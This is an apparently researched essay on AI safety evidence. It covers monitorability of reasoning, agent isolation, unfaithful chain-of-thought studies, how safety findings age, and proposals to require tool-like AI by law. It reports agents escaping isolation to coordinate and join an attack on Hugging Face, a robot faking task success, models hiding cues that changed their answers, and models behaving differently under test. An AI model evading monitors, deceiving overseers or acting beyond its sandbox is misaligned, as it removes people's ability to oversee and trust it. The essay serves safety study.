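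Astra does change the network in one relevant way, by looping. A looped Transformer passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. This multiplies the serial steps, so a 100-layer network that ran every layer twice would have about 200 steps per token. OpenAI uses only a little looping and thinks it did little harm. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried more about the precedent. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, because other companies might take looping further.

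OpenAI also reported that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A fall in monitorability makes such counts harder to interpret, because the number of flags depends on two things:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share that the monitor catches

For example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases, it would have to catch only 45% of Astra's for the true rates to be equal. A fall that steep seems unlikely. Korbak, now at OpenAI, says that monitors that see both reasoning and actions still work reliably. But some of the improvement could come from the monitor missing more cases, and we can't tell how much from the number of flags.

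Monitorability may also be recoverable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

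If an agent is equally likely to delete a file or keep it, the uncertainty is one bit. If a reader can use the agent's reasoning to predict its choice correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. In three models set up with degraded reasoning, the extra training restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and it also helped models without that problem. This is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the training would work on a model like Astra. Mutual information is also just as high when the reasoning is in a private code as when it is in plain English, so developers would need to test legibility separately.

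### "Components are isolated"

Drexler wanted bounded tasks with nothing carried over between them, and Ought wanted steps that did not share the wider context. This isolation was supposed to stop components from combining into something nobody had approved. The rewritten condition restricts information flow so that anything one agent produces can affect another agent's actions only through channels on a written list.

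Testers can check this by giving each agent a unique random string and searching for it in every other agent's inputs. They can also change only one agent's inputs and see whether another agent's behaviour changes. Unlike monitorability, this condition allows a very strict threshold, since one string in the wrong place is a failure.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to isolate them from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, so a description of the architecture would have been accurate even though information was flowing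 between the agents.

The agents' behaviour as a group also fits Leveson's account. According to METR, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Someone who looked only at each agent's own task might have seen a poor result where the group had made progress. Drexler expected bounded tasks to limit the consequences of each component's mistakes, which assumes that components don't pool their efforts.

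METR's account has its own limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, because any exchange of messages would have broken the isolation, whether there were 1,000 agents or 1,500.

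A test's result can depend on when it is run. A few hours after the first message, just over 50 agents had joined in. If OpenAI had been running 30,000 agents, a random check of 50 would have had about an 8% chance of finding at least one participant at that point, and about an 87% chance once 1,200 had joined. A single check before launch would have found nothing. OpenAI has since said that it is investing in automated tests that attack its boundaries continuously, and that many workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter standard. Pausing workloads attaches a consequence to a failed test, which many published safety claims lack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that, under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents stay inside their test environments.

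### What measurement can't provide

A test covers only the cases that somebody tried. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, which allows up to 100 failures in 10,000 uses. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A property that follows from the system's design also covers untested cases, as long as the reasoning behind it is right.

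Measured properties can also decline from one model to the next, and a threshold set relative to the previous model can miss the decline. Suppose a company allows each new model to be up to five points less monitorable than the one before. After six models, a monitor that once caught 90% of misbehaviour might catch only 60%, even though every model passed. The threshold should therefore be a fixed minimum score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers publish monitorability scores in system cards and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training.

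Another danger is a claim so vague that no result could contradict it. "The model's reasoning is sufficiently monitorable" sounds like a system property, but the position paper itself acknowledged that nobody knows what level is sufficient. A developer can get a number by starting from the harm:

expected missed cases = attempts × (1 − share caught)

A safety claim that relies on a monitor should state both the monitor's catch rate and its false alarm rate. If a company expects 20 serious attempts a year and will accept one missed case, the monitor has to catch 95% of them. At a million runs a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 alerts a day, and a team that can review only 100 will ignore the rest.

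Even a clear claim may go untested. The UK AI Security Institute did not have enough time with Astra to complete its tests of monitorability in agents, so most of the public evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. A funder who pays for a claim about a system property should ask who will have the access and time to test it.

### Architectural claims worth keeping

These problems are a good reason to keep some architectural claims as evidence in a safety case. Design still matters under Leveson's argument, and safety engineers usually prefer removing a hazard through design to detecting it afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases can include analysis of components as well as the whole system. For example, a spending limit that the bank enforces applies even to plans that no tester has thought of, and an auditor can confirm it in minutes.

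Design claims can also give earlier warning, because a developer knows that it is adding loops to a network months before anyone can measure how the loops affect monitorability. The best reason for trusting written reasoning was also a fact about a design, the Transformer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. Its safety case works only if leading systems continue to look like language models with monitorable reasoning, or if somebody trains another model to translate what they produce. It also requires tests of which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing anything down.

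A design claim is safest to keep when its owner writes down what would end it:

| Design claim | What it supports | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Training never credits a step with later rewards | Agents have no incentive to set up a reward that people wouldn't approve | Approval scores that depend on real or simulated outcomes |
| Long reasoning has to pass through text | A complicated harmful plan leaves something to read | Reasoning in hidden numbers, many loops, or a model that can do the task without writing |
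| Software outside the model caps spending, memory and network access | One agent can do only limited damage | Agents that pool their allowances, or a cap that fails under attack |

The last row shows why such claims also need a claim about the whole system. A $50 cap for each agent is a sound design, but 700 cooperating agents could spend $35,000 without any of them exceeding it. The safety case also needs a limit on total spending and a test that agents can't combine their budgets undetected.

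## Testing whether a safety finding carries over to new systems

Researchers can test a system property on any new model, but the results they already have come from particular models, and developers soon replace those. A safety finding can then lose value in three ways:

- It becomes false. The same test on newer systems gives a different answer.
- It stays true, but only of systems that nobody uses for important work.
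- Its method survives and its numbers don't. Someone has to run the test again, but nobody has to invent it again.

Someone who calls all three "out of date" may discard a good test along with an old measurement, or keep citing a result about systems that no longer matter.

### Learning from human preferences

The best example of a method that survived began with simulated robots and Atari games. Nobody can easily write a formula for a good backflip, but most people recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train agents:

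1. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A network called a reward predictor learns to give higher total rewards to the clips people prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise the predicted reward, while people go on comparing new clips.

If the predictor gives the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

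With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 73%.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from another 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a lot in most of the seven games but never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert. The timing of feedback also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

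Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined human preferences with expert demonstrations and beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied reward learning to text. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change a model's style, but used 60,000 for summarising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that people preferred its models' summaries to human-written ones and to those of much larger models trained only on examples.

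The method's weakness carried over too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to succeed. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences from the source, and raters liked the results, possibly because the raters relied on simple rules of thumb. Both the robot and the summarising models had learned from human judgements of how the work looked, so it makes sense that a problem with those judgements remained when the network and task changed.

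The safety benefit is harder to transfer. A person can tell within two seconds whether a robot has landed on its feet, but can't tell from a research report which studies its writer skipped. So the method's success on language models doesn't show that people can still supervise the work.

### Interpretability tools on recurrent networks

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network, so a new network design threatens it more directly than it threatens most other safety work. A Transformer can access every earlier token in its input, while a recurrent network compresses those tokens into a fixed-size state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools built for Transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model and BTLM, a Transformer of similar size trained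 on the same dataset.

One tool steers a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. Researchers record the model's average activity when it chooses answers that show a behaviour, subtract its average when it chooses the opposite answers, and add the difference to its activity as it runs. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little effect in either model on several behaviours, including flattery.

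Another tool, the tuned lens, extracts a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. In the recurrent networks, as in Transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth.

For the last tool, they trained models to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right answers when it contained "Alice". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy Alice questions and tested whether it could recover the right answers to hard Bob questions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. One common kind of probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. Its scores depended far more on the task than on the network, ranging across eleven tasks from 0.46 to 0.97 on Mamba and from 0.48 to 0.96 on BTLM. A retest on only one or two tasks could therefore have made the probe look nearly perfect or no better than chance on either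 network.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the interpretability tools they tested largely worked without modification. The tuned lens, for example, needs each layer to add an update to a running total, which layers in both Transformers and Mamba do. It came from work on Transformers but doesn't depend on attention, the part that Mamba replaces. Checking which parts of an architecture a tool depends on can therefore help predict whether it will work on other systems.

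According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many interpretability techniques don't directly apply to recurrent networks, and mixture-of-experts models also cause problems. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. A researcher who alters the activity in one layer to study its effect may also change which subnetworks run later, and can't easily separate the direct effect of the alteration from the effect of the new routing. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so this problem already affects models in use, whereas recurrent networks have not displaced the Transformer.

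### Did unfaithful reasoning go away?

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, for instance by reordering the answer options or having the user suggest an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option and justified it in detail without mentioning the reordering. This is a serious finding for anyone who relies on readable reasoning.

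Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave two reasons not to worry much about biased prompts. The model inside a language agent would not receive them, and when they tried similar prompts on GPT-4, it gave no incorrect answers or reasoning. They did not report how many prompts they tried. If a bias changed 10% of GPT-4's answers, a test of 20 prompts would miss the effect about 12% of the time.

A larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which is that the test combines two quantities:

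silent influence = share of answers the cue changes × share of those where the reasoning leaves the cue out

Faithfulness concerns whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue that changed its answer. If a cue changes no answers, there is no influence to mention or omit, so the GPT-4 result can show only that newer models are harder to sway. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) also supports this, finding that larger models tended to be less susceptible to cognitive biases, although nearly all the models tested showed some.

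Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also found that a user's opinion had less influence on current models, so they attributed the opinion to a Stanford professor instead. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which, like o1, learn to think at length before answering. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, kept the cases where it switched to the cued answer, and had another model judge whether the reasoning mentioned the cue's influence.

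| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-4o, a successor to the model that had seemed immune, was the best ordinary model on the long argument. With cues that worked, the original finding returned for ordinary models and held in a weaker form for reasoning models. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", almost no model of either kind generated text acknowledging that the question had changed its answer.

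The improvement in reasoning models counts against the simple view that outcome training ruins written reasoning. Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models learned from reward models that judged the whole response, while DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended mainly on the final answer. When they used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it preferred responses that hid the cue. This evidence is indirect because they could not test the reward models that developers had used, but it is consistent with the earlier warning that rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less honest.

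Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint and found that its output acknowledged their influence 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the study on 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 cases where a hint had changed an answer. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young offers three explanations for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

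The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured faithfulness rate. Young scored every case twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with keyword rules backed by three other models. The overall rate was 69.7% with Sonnet and 82.6% with the other method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with Sonnet (68.3%) and first with the other method (98.9%). With Sonnet, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size explained almost none of the variation. Tracking faithfulness from year to year requires keeping the hints and the judge constant, because otherwise a change in the rate may come from the test.

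Other studies suggest that the improvement is narrow:

- *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for realistic biases, such as ones involving demographic details, instead of planted hints. A reasoning model and a standard model had the same number of biases that they never mentioned.
- *Walk the Talk?* (2025) scored the faithfulness of explanations at 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order means little, but there is no sign of steady progress.
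- *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 models cues about which option someone preferred. Every model's reasoning was less likely to state that it was acting on the preference when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user.

The last result is also evidence against the claim that language agents would not receive biased prompts, since agents read web pages and files containing other people's opinions.

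A monitor with access to the models' reasoning would often learn about the hint, but a customer who sees only the final answer usually would not. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Developers have since run into the same obstacle as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Recent Anthropic system cards say that hint-based tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness no longer work because newer models ignore the hints. The LessWrong post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disagrees, though it describes itself as no more rigorous than a student research project at the halfway stage. If Anthropic is right, the tests no longer provide evidence about whether a model's reasoning is faithful, and a model that ignores the hints should not be counted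 as having passed.

Tests of whether models admit that a hint influenced them may also make models look worse than they are. Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time without any cue. If a hint seems to change 20% of answers, but 2 of those 20 percentage points are due to chance, then the model has no influence to admit in one in ten of the apparent cases.

### True of agents that nobody uses

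Some reinforcement learning experiments on goal misgeneralisation are good candidates for findings that stayed true as the field moved to new systems. In one, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise, an agent learned to collect apples and shields in a grid full of monsters, and it kept collecting shields after researchers removed the monsters. In another, an agent learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. The mistake persisted even when some of the training mazes had the cheese in other places.

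Nothing has refuted these results, but they come from agents that know only a maze, and nobody uses such agents for important work. Researchers also can't run the test on a language model without rewriting it as text, as Çağatan and Zhao did with some classic safety tasks. It is hard to say how little later researchers used the original environments, since no one seems to have counted. The concept has lasted better than the experiments. For example, researchers have suggested that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, showed the same problem when it explained how to steal without getting caught.

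### How quickly the evidence ages

Several researchers have measured how far published studies lag behind current models. Most of the studies they counted are about what models can do, so these measurements are only a rough guide to the lag in safety research.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 citing papers. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter period of active scientific use. At that rate, a model released three years after another would stay in active use for less than half as long.

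Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined a small, non-random sample of 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) examined a far larger set of medical papers and put the average delay at about six quarters by mid-2026, and it was growing.

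Age in days doesn't show how much models have changed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Among papers that gave their test dates and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates.

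None of these figures measures how many findings have become false. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Iacono uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and does not estimate a rate of decay. No one appears to have published a half-life for safety findings.

### What a half-life would look like

Calculating one is easy once someone has the data. Suppose that researchers retest a set of findings after 12 months and 60% still hold. If findings fail at a constant rate, then

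half-life = 12 × ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.6 = 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.511 ≈ 16 months

About 36% of findings would still hold after two years and 22% after three. The 60% is invented, so the 16-month half-life is only an illustration and shouldn't be used in budgeting. Even a measured figure would be uncertain. If 12 of 20 retests succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be about 36% to 81%, and the half-life could be anywhere from 8 to 39 months.

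The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because some findings are more fragile than others. If 40% fail within a year and the rest never do, 60% still hold after three years, whereas the formula predicts 22%. Failures also probably come in groups, because a new training method can undermine many findings at once, with few failures during the rest of the year. Some findings also hold again after failing. Someone keeping records in 2023 might have marked unfaithful reasoning as a failed replication, then had to restore it in 2025.

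A single curve would also mix different kinds of claim. Iacono expects rankings and accuracy scores to go out of date quickly, while patterns of error may persist even when the scores change. A research group would learn more by tracking effects, numbers and methods separately, and by measuring time in model generations as well as months.

### A protocol for retesting

A group that wants to know whether a finding carries over can follow these steps:

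1. *Fix the claim and the effect size.* Before running anything, write down the smallest result that would count as the same effect. For example: "When a cue changes an answer, the reasoning leaves it out at least 30% of the time." Name the models, the cues and the judge.
2. *Check that the test still works.* Measure how often the cue changes answers, and how often answers change without it. Estimating a rate to within 10 points takes about 96 changed answers. That means 480 questions if the cue changes 20% of answers, and 9,600 if it changes 1%.
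3. *Repeat the original result.* Run the old model alongside the new ones, so that a difference can't come from a new prompt or judge. The old model may be gone. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers that came out after the company had already withdrawn the model they tested. Keeping an open-weight model in every study gives later researchers something to rerun.
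4. *Vary architecture and capability separately.* Compare systems of similar ability built in different ways, then weaker and stronger systems built in the same way.
5. *Score the results with two judges*, and have people check a sample of the cases where they disagree.
6. *Report everything*, including the exact model version, the date and the settings.

The fourth step is the hardest, but existing studies offer some useful pairs. Mamba and BTLM shared their training text and had similar sizes, so comparing them came close to isolating the effect of network design. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek model that Chua and Evans tested came from the same pretrained model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of later training. But that training also made DeepSeek-R1 more capable. To separate the effects of training method and capability, researchers would need a stronger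 ordinary model that matches DeepSeek-R1's scores. If that model hid cues as often as the weaker one did, the kind of training would be the more likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1's better result.

An agenda built on composed systems should test early whether one finding carries over to new models. Young reports that Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's reasoning became more faithful when it first split a question into subquestions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also cites their work as evidence that faithfulness depends on how people elicit the reasoning. If splitting questions still makes the reasoning models of 2026 more faithful, composition has a safety advantage that doesn't depend on winning benchmarks. If those models are just as faithful without the splitting, there is one less reason to accept composed systems being less competitive.

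A retest can show that the effect is present, show that it is clearly smaller than the stated minimum, or yield too few usable cases to tell. The last result needs its own label, because otherwise people will read it as good news. It's reasonable to look for a stronger cue then, as Chua and Evans did, but using a new cue makes it a new test. Someone who tries 20 cues and publishes only the one that worked will find almost any effect in almost any model, so the report should also list the 19 that failed.

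Researchers have the least reason to publish a retest when the original finding fails to carry over, particularly if that finding supports their own agenda. A funder can pay for the retest along with the original study and withhold the last payment until the retest is published, whatever the result. A public list of these retests would also provide data for measuring the half-life of safety findings.

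## Requiring tool-like AI by law

Governments could try to prevent a shift to a new architecture by requiring tool-like AI, rather than leave researchers to rewrite claims and repeat tests afterward. Tool-like AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks on request and doesn't pursue open-ended goals by itself. If tools performed as well as agents, developers would need little pressure to build them. A legal requirement therefore matters mostly if tools perform worse, and it would then have to withstand developers' financial incentive to break it.

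### The tool AI debate

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known case for tools. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it did not recommend one that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought the charity had neglected a safer option, which he illustrated with Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He described tools and agents as programs with the same first step:

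1. Work out which action would best achieve a given aim, using a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user that action and its likely consequences (a tool), or carry it out (an agent).

If programmers can separate these steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to deceive anyone, because it has no overall aim that deception would serve. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theories, and that the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. So his case for tools already relied partly on enforcement, though he did not propose a law.

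Yudkowsky (2012), replying for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that the second step is much harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as promised. The tool also needs some standard for choosing what to tell the user. If the standard is good outcomes, it might make a false prediction because the user will then do the right thing. If the standard is the user's happiness, it might persuade the user to take drugs.

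Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because consulting a human usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but thought that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

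The point about standards has held up best. Unlike Google Maps, which nobody trained on how drivers react to its routes, some language models have learned to flatter users through training on human ratings. Taking away a model's ability to act doesn't remove this tendency.

*Tools want to become agents* adds a problem that can arise without deception. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be faster and cleverer than anyone on the user's staff. The best plan may then be to let the AI run the project, and a user who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent.

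In 2016 Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons why tools would lose to agents. Agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. They should also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. A pure tool is limited to what its designers give it. If Gwern is right, a company that keeps to tools falls behind in the quality of its advice as well as in speed.

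Critics have answered that choosing training examples takes far less autonomy than running a business unsupervised. There are many degrees of autonomy between giving advice and acting alone, and even the programs that trade shares in microseconds work under tight limits. Another reply is that much of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, without taking any actions. Later evidence partly supports both sides. Models such as GPT-4 got their broad knowledge from prediction, but reinforcement learning then added a lot of ability, as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed.

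If prediction alone provides most of an AI system's ability, a country could ban agents and still keep most of the benefits of AI. But the ban would also be easier to break, because turning a legal tool into an illegal agent would take only a little more training and some software.

### What current proposals would restrict

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for favouring tools by law. Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he uses "Tool AI" to mean AI that lacks this combination and stays under human control. For instance, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an AI that answers difficult questions on any subject can be general and intelligent but passive.

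His plan sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have in a strong form:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits, approved by national authorities |
| All three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
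| Any model over the computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limits in the last row are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model, and countries could change them by agreement. A trained agent below these limits would be legal if its developer could meet the requirements for all three properties. Aguirre's plan would therefore make agents expensive to build without forbidding them outright, although he hopes companies will decide not to build the most powerful ones.

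The chapter *How to not build AGI* relies on liability while regulators are still writing detailed rules. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a safe harbour, under which ordinary rules would apply and an injured person would usually have to prove fault.

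In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre recommends composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways people can follow. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. Ought and Drexler wanted something similar, but they hoped such systems would win customers on their merits. Aguirre would add legal pressure. He admits that forgoing more powerful AI would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost".

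*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024, asks countries to pass laws and create institutions that would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, with international institutions to make the arrangement last. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, that can break out of their environment, or whose abilities nobody can bound. In a discussion of the plan, its team explained that the ban on AI improving AI covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. Of these proposals, this comes closest to regulating a training method. But it wouldn't exempt a composed system of the kind Ought built, because although the scaffold is human-written code, the language model inside it is a found system.

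ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* says the group has since drafted bills for the UK and the US. It also lists a requirement that companies show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

Some non-agentic designs don't depend on a law. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own in the world. One of its two main parts would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a stated level of uncertainty. Other developers could also use it as a guardrail, by asking how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues urged policymakers to favour this approach, but it is a research programme that could be useful without a ban on agents,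 and its use as a guardrail assumes that other people will build them.

The most prominent recent bill would instead ban AI systems based on their capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the legislation "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text and that support was unclear. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in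 place.

That bill would not favor tool-like AI over agents. The ban would cover a passive system that answered every question better than a human expert but not a moderately capable agent, though the pause might cover both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that likewise focuses on the scale of training and on dangerous research. Supporters of tool-like AI could back either measure but would still need a separate rule to keep agents from displacing tools.

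### How an inspector would tell a tool from an agent

Karnofsky's definition suggests classifying a system by what it can do at its last step, as a tool if it displays a plan and as an agent if it carries the plan out. An inspector can check this quickly by listing the actions that the software allows.

OpenAI's deep research agent shows why the list isn't enough. Someone who asks it about iron supplements gets a report and decides what to do, just as a driver does with a suggested route. But OpenAI trained the system end to end to plan and revise its own searches. Karnofsky said a tool could collect data through simple, safe actions its designers chose in advance. A web search may qualify, but he did not have in mind a system that learned from thousands of attempts which searches lead to a well-rated report.

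Inspecting how a model was trained would reveal this difference. Aguirre describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to train a model. With this proof, an inspector could in principle confirm that a developer had never rewarded the model for completing whole tasks. But the developer would have to use these chips for all of its training and reveal enough about its code to make the proof meaningful. Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as a whole task. Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps, yet many people would still regard a model that can do it as a tool.

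The remaining option is to test what the system can do, which depends partly on its scaffold. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". To qualify as passive, a system must remain very limited even after modest modification. Sanders and Casar's definition also covers systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. These clauses are necessary because a developer could otherwise sell a model without a scaffold and let customers add one. As early as June 2020, probably within weeks of OpenAI making its models available to outside programmers, someone had connected one to a computer's command line and tried to make it work by itself.

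Both rules depend on what "easily" and "modest" mean. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. But in METR's tests with a basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model completed 5% of tasks, and further training raised that to 30%. If a law let a tool complete at most 10% of such tasks, the raw model would pass, but the further-trained one would fail as soon as a customer wrote a simple loop around it. If the law also counted further training as a modest modification, the raw model would fail too, as would almost any capable language model whose weights are public.

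A workable rule would need to give the inspector a fixed budget, for example two engineers for two weeks and a set amount of computing power for further training. The result would still go out of date, because someone may invent a better scaffold after the inspection that makes the model more autonomous without changing its weights. Regulators could repeat the tests every year, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

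*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. If so, a developer could fail a legal test of whether its system behaves like a tool without having tried to build an agent. Such a test would therefore be fairer to the public than a rule about what the developer intended, but much harsher on developers.

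Limits on computing power avoid most of these disputes. Counting operations doesn't require deciding what an agent is, and Aguirre says his limits are "relatively agnostic" about how the software is built. But for the same reason, they do little to protect any particular architecture. A trained agent just below the limit is as legal as a composed system of the same size. Scaffolds also weaken the limits. If a scaffold improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, as the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested, a model just under the limit could do work that lawmakers had expected only from a model trained with ten times as much compute.

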